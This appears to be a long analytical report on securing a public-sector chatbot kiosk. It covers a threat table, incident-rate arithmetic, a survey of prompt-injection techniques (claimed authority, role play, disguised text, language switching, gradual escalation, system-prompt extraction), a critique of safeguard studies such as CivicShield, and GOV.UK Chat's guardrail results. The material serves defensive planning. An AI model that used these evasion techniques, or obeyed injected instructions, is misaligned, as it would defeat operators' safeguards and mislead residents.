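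The assessment has little evidence about current practice. NCSC-IE invited 77 people to take a survey and received 12 replies, from eight government departments and four agencies but no local councils.

### Who the schemes were written for

None of these five schemes was designed with an anonymous visitor at a public terminal in mind. Microsoft's *The Threats To Our Products* first recommended STRIDE to the company's own product teams. OWASP and MITRE address AI applications of every kind. Vassilev and colleagues consider strangers who reach a model over the internet, but some of the responses they describe, such as banning malicious users or verifying identities, work only if the operator knows who the users are.

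NCSC-IE writes for the public sector, yet its five risk scenarios concern diplomatic analysis, medical diagnosis, tax refunds, an electricity grid and water monitoring. They include state-sponsored attackers and a disgruntled employee, but not someone misusing a town hall kiosk out of boredom.

For anonymous users online, the closest fit is the attacker profile from Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieval.) Their attacker:

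- uses only the normal public interface;
- cannot see the system prompt but can guess at it by probing;
- can add content to the chatbot's sources through legitimate channels, such as reviews or support tickets;
- can send as many queries as they like, using automated tools.

This describes the web version of a council chatbot well. At a kiosk, the last assumption is too pessimistic because a person standing at a screen can only type so fast and other people are waiting.

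Ahmed and colleagues leave out instructions delivered through images or sound. Invicti, a company that sells security testing, says in its post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that this route is increasingly viable and mostly undefended. The kiosk has a scanner and a microphone, and the council will find little tested advice for these two inputs.

No scheme will tell the council whether a visitor can reach the kiosk's power switch. Somebody has to go to the lobby and look.

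### The kiosk's threat table

The table below combines the results. The likelihoods are guesses for an invented terminal before any measures are in place. "High" means at least once a month, "medium" about once a year, and "low" less often. The post responsible for each measure is in brackets.

| Threat | Actor | Route | Harm | Likelihood | Measure and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about fees or documents | None; an honest visitor | Ordinary question, outdated page | Wasted trip, missed deadline | High | Link to the source page; regular checks of common questions (web editor) |
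| Rude or absurd reply | Prankster | Screen or microphone | Complaint, photo in the local paper | High | Output check; complete log (digital services manager) |
| Previous conversation still visible | Next visitor | Session left open | Exposure of debts or illness | High | Clear the session at the end and after a short idle time (kiosk supplier) |
| One person's appointment revealed | Ex-partner, neighbour | Lookup with known personal details | Stalking, violence | Medium | Require a code from the confirmation letter (appointments manager) |
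| Many appointments revealed | Fraudster | Steering the model into repeated lookups | Data breach affecting thousands | Low | Ordinary code releases one matching record per session (IT security officer) |
| Instruction planted on a web page | Club or other outside contributor | Nightly copy into the index | Misleading answers for everyone who asks about that subject | Low | Index only pages that staff write or approve (web editor) |
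| Instruction in a scanned letter | Author of the letter | Scanner | False summary, unwanted lookup | Low | Disable lookups once a session contains scanned text (digital services manager) |
| Escape from the kiosk application | Skilled or persistent visitor | Touch screen, exposed port | Access to the council's network | Medium | Kiosk mode, locked casing, separate network (IT security officer) |
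| Terminal unusable | Vandal, heavy user | Endless requests, jammed printer | No service, higher bills | Medium | Session and spending limits; staffed desk as a fallback (front-desk manager) |
| Supplier's login stolen | Organised attacker | Remote maintenance account | Every log and every appointment exposed | Low | Individual accounts with a second login step (contract manager) |

Kiosk mode is a setting that confines a public terminal to one application and hides the operating system.

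Only a few of the ten threats in the table depend on a visitor manipulating the model, so a council that spent its whole security budget on a filter for suspicious prompts would leave most of the threats unaddressed.

Ranking the threats by likelihood puts rude replies near the top and the stolen login near the bottom, while ranking them by harm nearly reverses that order. Multiplying likelihood by harm is the common compromise, but it can give a frequent nuisance the same score as a rare disaster. A small team does better to deal first with anything that could injure somebody or expose many people, however unlikely, and to sort the rest by how often it happens. Under that rule, the appointment lookups, the network and the supplier's login come first. The session left open probably belongs with them, since it is easy to fix and the leak would otherwise happen every month.

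### Estimating incidents

For threats that involve talking the model round, a simple formula gives a first idea of scale:

incidents a year = sessions × attempt rate × success rate

Suppose the kiosk has 50,000 sessions a year, about 200 on each working day. Suppose also that visitors try to misdirect it in 2% of sessions and that 0.5% of those attempts succeed. That makes 1,000 attempts and 5 incidents. All three inputs are assumptions, and the result changes a great deal when they do:

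| Sessions | Attempt rate | Success rate | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.25 |
| 250,000 (with a web version) | 2% | 0.5% | 25 |
| 50,000 | 2% | 5% | 50 |
| 50,000 | 10% | 5% | 250 |

The council will soon know the number of sessions, and it can estimate the attempt rate by reading a sample of its logs. The success rate is the least reliable input. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time without the defences and 11.3% with them. At 11.3%, the kiosk would have 113 incidents a year instead of 5.

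That figure is probably too high for a lobby, because researchers choose attacks that are likely to work, while most visitors will type something silly and give up. The three models in the test are also older than those a council would buy today. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may underestimate what somebody with more time, resources or luck could do. An attack success rate measured by the supplier is best treated as the lowest plausible value.

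The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but people copy what works. If a pupil finds a phrase that makes the kiosk swear and shares it with the school, the success rate for that phrase may be close to 100% until somebody fixes the kiosk. An average of five incidents a year could therefore mean four years with none and then 25 in a week.

The bigger problem is that the formula counts incidents and ignores their size. Suppose the appointments database holds 20,000 people, and one successful attack in every 1,000 exposes all of them, while each of the others affects one person. With 5 incidents a year, the large breach has a yearly probability of 0.005, or one in 200. The expected number of people affected is then:

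- about 5 a year from the small incidents;
- 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 a year from the large breach.

The breach accounts for about 95% of the expected harm, yet it barely changes the count of 5. Even the figure of 100 is misleading, because the breach would expose no one in almost every year and 20,000 people in one. The chance of that one bad year during a five-year contract is about 1 in 40, which is a more useful figure to give a committee.

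The calculation also shows where a measure would help most. Halving the success rate with a better filter would halve the expected harm from the breach, to 50 people a year. If ordinary code limits each session to one record, and attackers can't get round that limit, the same attack exposes one person instead of 20,000 and its expected harm falls almost to zero, though the kiosk would still have five incidents a year.

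The formula does not cover planted instructions, because the person who plants them needs no session at the kiosk. Ahmed and colleagues point out that one poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. If 3% of visitors ask about parking and a notice with a hidden instruction stays in the index for a month, about 125 sessions will retrieve it. The council might record that as a single incident or miss it entirely.

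### Owners, accepted risks and revisions

Each measure needs an owner with the authority and budget to carry it out. It is better to name a post than a person, because people leave. Measures assigned to "the project team" tend to have no owner once the project ends. The supplier can own a task, such as clearing sessions, but a named council officer should check that it happens.

Some risks will remain, and the council should record the ones it decides to accept. An entry for the example kiosk might read: "A determined visitor will sometimes get a rude reply. We accept this because the reply appears only on that visitor's screen and the log will show how it happened. We will reconsider if it happens more than ten times in a month." The entry should be dated and name a senior officer who would have to defend the decision in public. Without such a record, the first rude reply reported in the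 newspapers looks like negligence, and the council may respond by switching off a service that was working as expected.

A threat model also goes out of date. New functions change it most, but an update that nobody thinks of as a security matter can change it too. NCSC-IE cites Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended in 2023 because it had given harmful dieting advice after a move to generative AI. No attacker was involved, and NCSC-IE attributes the failure to too little testing and risk assessment around the update. A council should ask for a contract term that requires its supplier to give notice before replacing the underlying model, and should go through the table again before the public uses the new one.

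## How do people talk a chatbot out of its instructions, and how well do safeguards stop them?

The success rate was the least reliable number in the kiosk's incident estimate. It depends on what visitors try and which safeguards the operator has put in place. Researchers have measured both, but mostly in laboratories and often with far more severe attacks than a town hall is likely to see.

### The kinds of direct injection

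Most kinds of direct injection need no technical skill, and people mix them freely.

Some visitors *claim authority*. Somebody at the example kiosk might say they are from the council's IT department and have suspended the usual rules. The model can't check a staff pass as a clerk would, because it has only the text to go on. Formatting can work as well as a job title. *CivicShield*, a proposal for protecting government chatbots (Patil, 2026), reports that the security company HiddenLayer got past the safeguards of all the major models with a single prompt that resembled a configuration file. Claimed authority yields little against a service that only answers questions, because there are no staff functions to unlock. At most, the chatbot drops its usual tone or discusses something it should have declined.

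In *role play*, the visitor asks the model to answer as somebody else. Kumari's *Explained* gives the examples of a fictional character, a researcher and a security expert, all free of the usual restrictions. The model may then treat a forbidden request as part of a story and reply in character, as with the rude limerick about the mayor. From the published screenshots, I guess that pranksters like this kind best because the result is funny.

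*Disguised text* uses coded words, odd spellings or other scrambling that a filter doesn't recognise but the model can decode. It is useful only for getting another request past a check.

A *switch of language* can do the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the conversation moves into a language that a weaker monitoring model can't process. A public service can't refuse other languages, since many residents need them. The visitor gets whatever they could have got in English, but the output check, or an officer reading the log, is less likely to notice.

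*Gradual escalation* starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. The model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so each new request looks like a modest extension of something it has already done. Kumari reports that Microsoft described a version called Crescendo in 2024 and said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. The method is much better suited to a campaigner with an hour to spend getting a chatbot to insult a minister than to someone using a kiosk in a lobby, particularly if the kiosk limits session length.

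In *system prompt extraction*, a visitor tries to get the chatbot to reveal the operator's instructions. If the council has kept secrets out of them, the visitor sees only routine guidance on matters such as tone and bin collections. A reporter might still find something newsworthy, such as an instruction not to discuss a controversial planning decision, and later attackers learn which rules to get around.

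People who study dangerous AI would consider these gains trivial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its most important component is what the attacker gains beyond existing tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, and a jailbreak that adds nothing scores zero on that component. Most jailbreaks of a council chatbot would score zero on it, because anyone who wants malicious code can get it from another model with weaker safeguards. The forum points out that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful. The scale doesn't measure some of the harms to a council, such as bad publicity in the local paper or a bill for someone using the chatbot to do their homework.

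### What each safeguard does, and how it fails

Operators can choose among half a dozen common safeguards. Ahmed and colleagues combined some of these in a layered defence that cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. They also tested the parts separately, which allows a rough comparison.

**Firmer system prompts** are the cheapest safeguard. The operator states the rules more strictly, repeats them after the visitor's message, or labels each piece of text with its source and tells the model which source takes precedence. Ahmed and colleagues combined labels with a scan of retrieved documents for suspicious instructions. Without other safeguards, this combination reduced attack success to 51.8% and affected only 1.3% of legitimate queries. Attacks still succeed because the model receives the stricter rules as text in the same stream as the attack. A council should still write a clear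 prompt because it costs almost nothing, but shouldn't rely on it to stop attacks.

**Training a model to rank instructions** makes it more likely to follow the operator over the user, and the user over a retrieved document, when their instructions conflict. The model's maker does this by training it on examples of such conflicts. A council can't train a rented model this way, but it can choose one whose maker has. Unfamiliar phrasing can still lead the model to follow the wrong instruction.

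Buying the most capable model does not remove the need for safeguards. AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Ahmed and colleagues found GPT-4o only modestly harder to misdirect than two much smaller models. They suggest, plausibly, that a model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow injected ones more reliably.

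**Input classifiers** check a visitor's message before it reaches the main model. A simple classifier compares the message with a list of known attack phrases. A more elaborate one is a small model, trained on attacks and honest questions, that scores each message. The operator sets the score at which the software blocks a message, and a lower threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more residents with honest questions. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, input screening alone reduced the attack success rate to 44.2%, with a false positive rate of 5.1%.

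Classifiers do best on attacks similar to those in their training examples. Of 32 attacks that beat Ahmed and colleagues' complete defence, 12 had novel wording that the classifier missed. Patil cites research by the company Mindgard in which simple changes to characters evaded six popular guardrails, in some cases every time. A classifier also has to be fast and cheap to run, so it is usually much smaller than the model it protects, and the larger model can interpret some disguised messages that the classifier can't.

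**Output checks** examine the draft reply. In the same tests, they were the strongest of the three parts of the defence when used alone (38.6% attack success), probably because they can catch an attack whose result is visible in the reply, however it arrived. They also had the highest false positive rate, at 6.7%. They are good at spotting a copied system prompt, which software can compare with the original. They are worse at judging behaviour, and a polite, well-written but false statement about parking fines may pass every test of tone.

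If the kiosk shows words as the model produces them, an insult appears on the screen before the check has finished. To prevent this, the operator has to hold the reply back until the check is done, which adds a short wait.

**Topic limits** block requests outside the service's subject, and GOV.UK Chat's sorting step works partly this way. They are the obvious defence against people who want free essays or computer code, but they do little to stop someone who stays on topic, such as a fraudster who wants a screenshot that appears to approve a housing grant. A council's subjects also include drugs, violence and death, so its topic limit must allow many of the words that trigger filters.

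With **fixed replies**, the chatbot answers questions on chosen subjects from an approved list, as a level 1 chatbot does on every subject, so the worst result is the wrong item from that list. Fixed replies go out of date, though, and suit only questions the council can foresee. They make most sense for the few subjects where a badly worded sentence could hurt somebody, with the model handling the rest.

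All six control what the model is told or what it may say, but not what it may do. Limits on its actions matter more than these once the service holds personal records.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Suppliers usually test a safeguard against a fixed collection of known attacks, but real attackers see how the safeguard responds and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that got past 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority.

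AISI's testers have found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system they have tested, but finding one now takes much longer on the best-defended systems. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading system. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

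That improvement concerns requests for help with biological weapons, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of AISI's red team (the staff who attack systems to test them), contrasts about five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies notes that a model can therefore look robust in its maker's safety documentation while people post toxic replies from it soon after release. The 10-minute figure matters more to a council than the seven-hour one, and no model maker has worked on defending the council's rule against jokes about the mayor.

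In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had extracted hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

The cost of jailbreaking a chatbot varies widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker using the non-profit's own tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. An attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested cost $58, and a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one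 by this method would probably cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI calls its results a floor, not a certificate of safety, because it assumed a low-effort attacker and held some attacks back. It suggests that governments could use its minimum standard in procurement, which seems a sensible way to rule out careless suppliers. But the tests cover weapons and hacking, so a council would learn very little from a good score about whether a teenager can make the kiosk swear.

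### CivicShield: what the headline numbers mean

Patil's CivicShield is worth examining closely because it was designed for government chatbots, unlike nearly everything else in this field, and because its results are easy to misread. It proposes seven layers:

1. access controls outside the conversation, and system prompts that administrators sign cryptographically;
2. a pattern filter for known attacks, which first undoes common disguises;
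3. a "semantic firewall", which judges a message by its meaning;
4. a running risk score for the whole conversation;
5. an anomaly detector for statistically unusual conversations;
6. several different models that must agree on high-stakes answers;
7. human staff who review or take over difficult cases.

Patil tested simplified versions of four of them (the pattern filter, semantic firewall, risk score and anomaly detector) in a simulation. The semantic firewall, the most important of the four, converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It compares this embedding with the average for 15 sentences typical of attacks and the average for 15 typical of government business. It flags a message that is much closer to the attack average, and also flags messages that drift towards that average over the conversation.

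The simulation covered 716 attacks and 720 harmless scenarios. The four layers detected 72.9% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the harmless scenarios. Patil then changed the chatbot to answer and mark the conversation for review when the semantic firewall flagged a message but no other evidence supported the flag. This reduced the false positive rate to 2.9%.

The 72.9% and 2.9% in the abstract describe different settings, though readers could easily take them for one result. When CivicShield wrongly blocks only 2.9% of harmless scenarios, it blocks 29.3% of attacks, flags another 43.6% but lets the model answer them, and misses 27.1%. Patil argues that the flags still matter because they would activate the multi-model check and human review. That may be right, but the simulation included neither.

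The 2.9% is an average of very different cases. CivicShield blocked none of the harmless single questions, but it blocked 14% of the 150 harmless conversations with several turns. Patil put security-related wording into 40% of those conversations to make the test harder, so an ordinary council chatbot might block fewer. Still, residents do ask follow-up questions, and a test of single questions is a poor measure of how often they would be wrongly blocked.

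Of the 716 attacks, 516 came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two public collections that researchers use to compare safeguards. Patil submitted these as plain requests for harmful content, without trying to persuade the chatbot to break its instructions. On these requests, the firewall mainly detects subjects that sound like hacking. In the JailbreakBench set, it detected all 10 requests about malware, 3 of 10 for sexual content and 2 of 10 for harassment or discrimination. A prankster in a town hall is much more likely to try harassment or sexual content than malware.

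CivicShield detected all 70 of the attacks that escalated or drifted gradually, typically about halfway through the conversation. This is its most promising result, since many filters check one message at a time. But Patil wrote those attacks, and the system detected 70% of Patil's imitations of JailbreakBench requests, compared with 47% of the actual JailbreakBench requests.

### Do the failure rates of layers multiply?

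The case for seven layers rests on a simple calculation. If an attack gets past layer *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the layers fail independently, then it gets past all of them with probability

*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*

Patil estimates that a gradual attack has a 0.30 chance of getting past the semantic firewall, 0.15 for the risk score, 0.20 for the anomaly detector and 0.05 for human review. Multiplying these gives a 0.00045 chance of getting past all four, or about one attack in 2,200.

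Treating filters as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose two filters each miss 30% of attacks. If the second catches the attacks the first one missed as often as it catches any others, only 9% get through both. If both miss the same attacks, the second filter adds no protection and 30% still get through.

Human review can't be independent of the three automatic layers in Patil's example. The reviewers' estimated miss rate of 0.05 assumes that they catch most *flagged* cases, but nobody reviews an attack that evades all three layers, because it has no flag. Without the reviewers, the share of attacks that get through is 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.9%, which is 20 times higher. Overlap between the three layers could raise it to as much as 15%, the miss rate of the best one. Patil acknowledges that layers can overlap, gives figures from 0.8% to 8.2% for different degrees of overlap, and says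 that somebody needs to measure the overlap.

The simulation gives a partial measure of how independent the two safeguards are. The semantic firewall missed 121 of the 416 HarmBench requests. The anomaly detector flagged 16.8% of all the requests, so if it were independent of the firewall, it should have caught about 20 of those 121, but it caught only one. This isn't surprising, because five of the detector's six measurements come from the same embeddings that the firewall uses, so the two will usually miss the same requests.

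The semantic firewall was the only layer to detect 43.6% of all the attacks. Without it, the other three layers would have detected 29.3%. The tested part of CivicShield is therefore one main filter, with some useful help from the other layers on long conversations. Whether the layers examine different evidence matters more than where their designs came from, though Patil argues that they fail differently because those designs come from different fields, such as aviation and immunology.

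The defence by Ahmed and colleagues comes closer to that. It has three parts:

- *Input screening* checks the visitor's words against known attack patterns and a trained classifier.
- *Context control* scans the retrieved passages and labels every piece of text as coming from the operator, the documents or the user.
- *Output auditing* checks the reply for a leaked system prompt, harmful content and a departure from the chatbot's expected manner.

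The team tested every combination, so the measured attack success can be compared with the rate predicted by multiplication. Input screening alone, for instance, let through 44.2/71.4 = 62% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

| Parts in use | Predicted by multiplying | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening and context control | 32.1% | 31.5% |
| Input screening and output auditing | 23.9% | 26.7% |
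| Context control and output auditing | 28.0% | 22.4% |
| All three | 17.3% | 11.3% |

Multiplying the rates for the individual parts predicts the combined result fairly well here. The complete defence does better than predicted, probably because its parts examine different text. Of the 284 attacks in the test set, 100 arrived in documents, where input screening is useless but the document scan can help. The complete defence added a median of only 61 milliseconds to each answer. NeMo Guardrails, a freely available toolkit, let 35.1% of attacks succeed with its default settings and had a false positive rate of 8.4%.

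There is reason for some caution about these results. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for the rare message that every part misses, and multiplying the parts' miss rates is unreliable in that case. With 32 successes in 284 attacks, statistical uncertainty alone means the true success rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 16%. The researchers tested single messages, yet they attribute five of the 32 successes to attacks built up over several turns. The attacks they list by source add up to 2,240, but their table shows 2,840.

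The false positive rate for all three parts together was 4.8%, which looks too good because it is lower than the rate for output auditing alone. The difference is only a few cases out of 224 honest queries and could be chance. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the earlier parts remove attacks that would otherwise have triggered the output audit, but they measured false positives on honest queries, which contain no attacks. An operator that adds a filter should expect to refuse more residents, unless a test on its own service shows otherwise.

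### One alarm in ten

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 questions, of which 200 are attacks, the same 2% as in the kiosk's incident estimate. At CivicShield's raw rates:

- real alarms: 200 × 0.729 ≈ 146
- false alarms: 9,800 × 0.138 ≈ 1,352

That makes 1,498 alarms, of which 146, or about one in ten, are real. If each of the example kiosk's 200 daily visitors asked one question, staff would get about 30 alarms a day, about 27 of them false, and would soon stop checking them carefully.

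The result depends on how common attacks are and how the operator sets the filter:

| Setting | Attacks in 10,000 questions | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivicShield, all flags | 200 | 146 | 1,352 | 9.7% |
| CivicShield, all flags | 50 | 36 | 1,373 | 2.6% |
| CivicShield, blocks only | 200 | 59 | 284 | 17% |
| Same detection, false positives at 2% | 200 | 146 | 196 | 43% |

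The false positive rate in real use might well be lower than 13.8%, because Patil chose many of the harmless test questions for their resemblance to harmful ones. A council's filter will mostly check routine questions, such as those about bin collections. But the last row shows that even at a 2% false positive rate, most alarms would still be false.

If a supplier quotes only a detection rate, the council should ask for the false positive rate at the *same* setting, and then do this calculation with its own number of questions.

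### Who gets refused

False alarms affect some residents more than others. Filters react to words and subjects that appear in both attacks and honest questions. A filter could be triggered by a man asking which benefits he can claim while on methadone, a woman asking how people usually trace somebody because she wants to keep her new address from a violent husband, or a student with an expired visa asking what happens if he reports a crime. All three have good reason to ask a public body. Patil gives the similar example of somebody asking about "controlled substances" in connection with healthcare benefits.

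Safeguards can also work against legitimate users. Patil expects anomaly detectors to flag the unusual phrasing of some non-native speakers and the conversations of some people with cognitive disabilities. Software that undoes disguised text may mangle Arabic or Chinese. Long conversations about a complicated benefits claim can accumulate a high risk score just because they touch on many sensitive subjects. These expectations are reasonable, but the simulation did not measure them for each group.

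A low average can hide a high rate of false blocks on some topics. The 284 false blocks in the table are 2.9% of the 9,800 honest questions, and the council's monthly report would show that figure. Suppose that 5% of the honest questions concern drugs, abuse or immigration but account for half of the false blocks. The chatbot would then refuse 142 of 490 such questions, or 29%, and 1.5% of the rest.

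Flagging a question without blocking it is kinder, but a member of staff may then read the conversation. The student with the expired visa might prefer a refusal. If the council uses flags, it needs to decide who may read the flagged conversations and for how long, and it should tell visitors before they start typing.

The wording of a refusal also matters, because "I can't help with that" may sound like the council's answer to the problem itself. Patil recommends "soft blocks", which offer another route, such as a transfer to staff. At the example kiosk, a soft block could show a phone number and directions to the front desk.

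Before launch, the council can write a few hundred genuine questions about domestic abuse, drugs and immigration, with help from the local women's refuge, a drugs service and an immigration adviser, and count how many the filter refuses on each subject. Where it refuses too many, a fixed reply often works better. If software recognises a question about domestic abuse before the attack filter runs, it can show the helpline number every time, and a prankster who triggers the reply will see only that number.

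## What has the UK government's GOV.UK Chat shown in practice?

GOV.UK Chat provides some figures on how often the public attacks a government chatbot and how much the safeguards slow it down for other users, which laboratory tests can't show. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that runs GOV.UK, has worked on the chatbot since 2023, tested it with the public twice and launched it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. GDS has also published much of the code and several decision records, which are developers' short notes on settled design questions.

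### What happens to a question

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but in October 2025 the chatbot could search only about 100,000 of them. According to DSIT, software checks each page's metadata, such as the document type, before adding it to the search index, and leaves out whole documents that are likely to contain personal data. A page outside the index can't appear in an answer, whatever a user types, so the filter protects the people named on GOV.UK more reliably than an instruction to the model would, provided it recognises the right pages.

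GOV.UK Chat's pattern check rejects questions containing details such as phone numbers, but it can't recognise an illness or a family quarrel. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* notes that users can state their salary. People volunteer a lot of information to anything that looks like a government contact. Staff had to remove personal information from several comments on the Government Digital Service (GDS) blog post about the chatbot's future, *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), left by people who had mistaken the comment box for a helpdesk. GDS keeps the chatbot's questions and answers for 12 months, including any personal information the check misses.

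Before GOV.UK Chat writes an answer, a separate call to a language model checks whether the question is a jailbreak attempt and returns only a pass or a fail, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a guide for developers. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a routing step in which the model chooses from a fixed set of responses. It classifies "Hi, how are you?" as a greeting, responds to a request for advice by suggesting where to go next, and sends a genuine question about guidance on to retrieval. Another model call then checks the draft answer against numbered rules on matters such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any rules the draft breaks.

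The input check may have a gap. The developers' guide describes it as a check on the user's question, but the chatbot also uses earlier messages to interpret each new one, according to the Government Digital Service's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). If the check covers only the latest question, it could miss gradual escalation across messages, and the answer check would have to catch the result.

The chatbot makes no decisions and takes no actions. According to DSIT's privacy notice for the second pilot, it can't access other departments' services or anything people enter when they apply for a passport. That makes it a level 2 service. Someone who got past every check would gain only some embarrassing text on their own phone, so attackers may have had little reason to try hard.

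### Why GDS checks answers as well as questions

GDS decided to add the answer check in July 2024, after a red team had exposed several problems. The developers did not believe they could fix these by rewriting the prompt, according to the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024). They considered three ways of checking answers:

| Option | Expected advantages | Expected drawbacks |
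|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Flexible; easy to see which rule an answer broke | Slower and dearer; more likely to hit the supplier's usage limits |
| One call that applies every rule | Faster and cheaper | Harder to see what went wrong; a long, complex prompt may fail |
| A model trained for the task | Accurate, with tailored replies | Needs a large training set, retraining and extra spending on each answer |

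The developers chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because in tests it gave good accuracy and took less time and money than separate calls. The deadline for the first pilot also influenced the choice, and the developers acknowledged that they would have no proper comparison with a specially trained model.

Checking all the rules in a single call probably weakened security less than it seems. Separate calls allow one check to fail without affecting the others, but if they all used the same model, a draft that wrongly passed one check might well pass the rest. The present version also reports which rules an answer broke, which avoids one of the expected drawbacks of a single call.

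The developers worried more about false positives than missed attacks because they considered the occasional inappropriate message acceptable in a closed pilot. That was reasonable when GDS had recruited every user, but a council that copies the design for an open service would need to reconsider how many of each error it can tolerate.

### 508 attempts and no reported success

The first pilot began in November 2024 on a web version, where 10,136 recruited users asked 23,838 questions. The second, in October 2025, involved 641 app users, who asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) counts 508 jailbreak attempts across both pilots and reports that the guardrails stopped them all.

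That is 1.9% of questions, whereas the incident estimate for the example kiosk assumed jailbreak attempts in 2% of sessions. Pilot users asked about 2.5 questions each, so if every attempt came from a different person, 4.7% of users tried to jailbreak the chatbot. If a few people made most of the attempts, the share was far lower. The kiosk's 2% is therefore believable but could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. People who sign up to test a chatbot may also behave differently from people who use a kiosk in a lobby.

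A run of 508 failures doesn't mean that no attempt could succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 508 fail is

(1 − *p*)<sup>508</sup>

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.59%, so 0.59% is the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

The bound holds only if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, and if GDS noticed every success. Attempts are not independent when somebody rewords the same idea ten times. They are also unlikely to have equal chances of success, since a rude request typed on impulse is less likely to work than a carefully prepared attack.

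The pilots also tested different systems. The Government Digital Service planned the first around OpenAI's models (*Pilot Technical Architecture*, 2024) and ran the second on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister, told Parliament that the second system had stopped every attempt, but did not say how many there had been (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About 90% of the questions came from the first pilot, so most of the 508 attempts probably did too.

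The bound rises quickly when the number of useful attempts falls:

| Assumption | Attempts that count | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 508 are independent and alike | 508 | 0.59% |
| GDS wrongly counted 1% of honest questions as attempts | about 248 | 1.2% |
| 100 people made them, each repeating one idea | 100 | 3.0% |
| Only the second pilot counts, with a proportional share of attempts | about 51 | 5.7% |

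At the kiosk's 1,000 attempts a year, the first row allows up to 6 incidents and the last up to 57.

Undetected successes are a bigger problem, because no formula corrects for them. GDS does not explain how it identified the 508 attempts. If they are the questions that failed the jailbreak check, the perfect record is nearly circular, since an attempt that fooled the check would not have been counted. Someone has to read conversations that no filter flagged to find such attempts. GDS staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from the first pilot, or 4.5% of the total, and reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the second. GDS also uses automatic monitoring that flags possible problems for people to review. A mild failure might still have gone unnoticed, though a spectacular one probably would not have.

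The count also comes from the operator itself. DSIT reports that outside testers from AISI and the IT Health Check, a separate government security test, found the chatbot resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail. Before the first pilot, GDS acknowledged that its internal testing had produced jailbreaks (DSIT, November 2024). It strengthened the guardrails after skilled testers had beaten an early version. The pilots are decent evidence that the strengthened chatbot stops casual attempts by the public, but weak evidence about determined attackers, who had little reason to target a chatbot that holds no records.

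### The price in seconds and refusals

GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS). Guardrails cause part of the delay, because each answer needs several model calls and the user sees nothing until the last check has finished. Another reason is that GDS puts accuracy first, and it found that the newest models were more capable but slower. When GDS tested four answer speeds on 144 people, satisfaction rose when answers seemed to arrive faster.

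A wait that is tolerable at home is more awkward at a shared kiosk, where other people are queuing. If the example kiosk's 200 daily visitors asked an average of 2.5 questions each, they would spend about an hour and a half a day in total waiting for answers.

The usual remedy is streaming, which displays the first part of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Pilot users liked it. But the Government Digital Service (GDS) uses guardrails that check the whole answer, so it would have to redesign some of them to allow streaming, and it expects that to take substantial work. GDS now plans to introduce streaming by March 2027, according to its roadmap page, *GOV.UK app*.

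The software could check each paragraph before displaying it, but a sentence that is safe in a complete answer may mislead users until its conditions appear. A council whose supplier already offers streaming should ask what the output check examines and when it runs.

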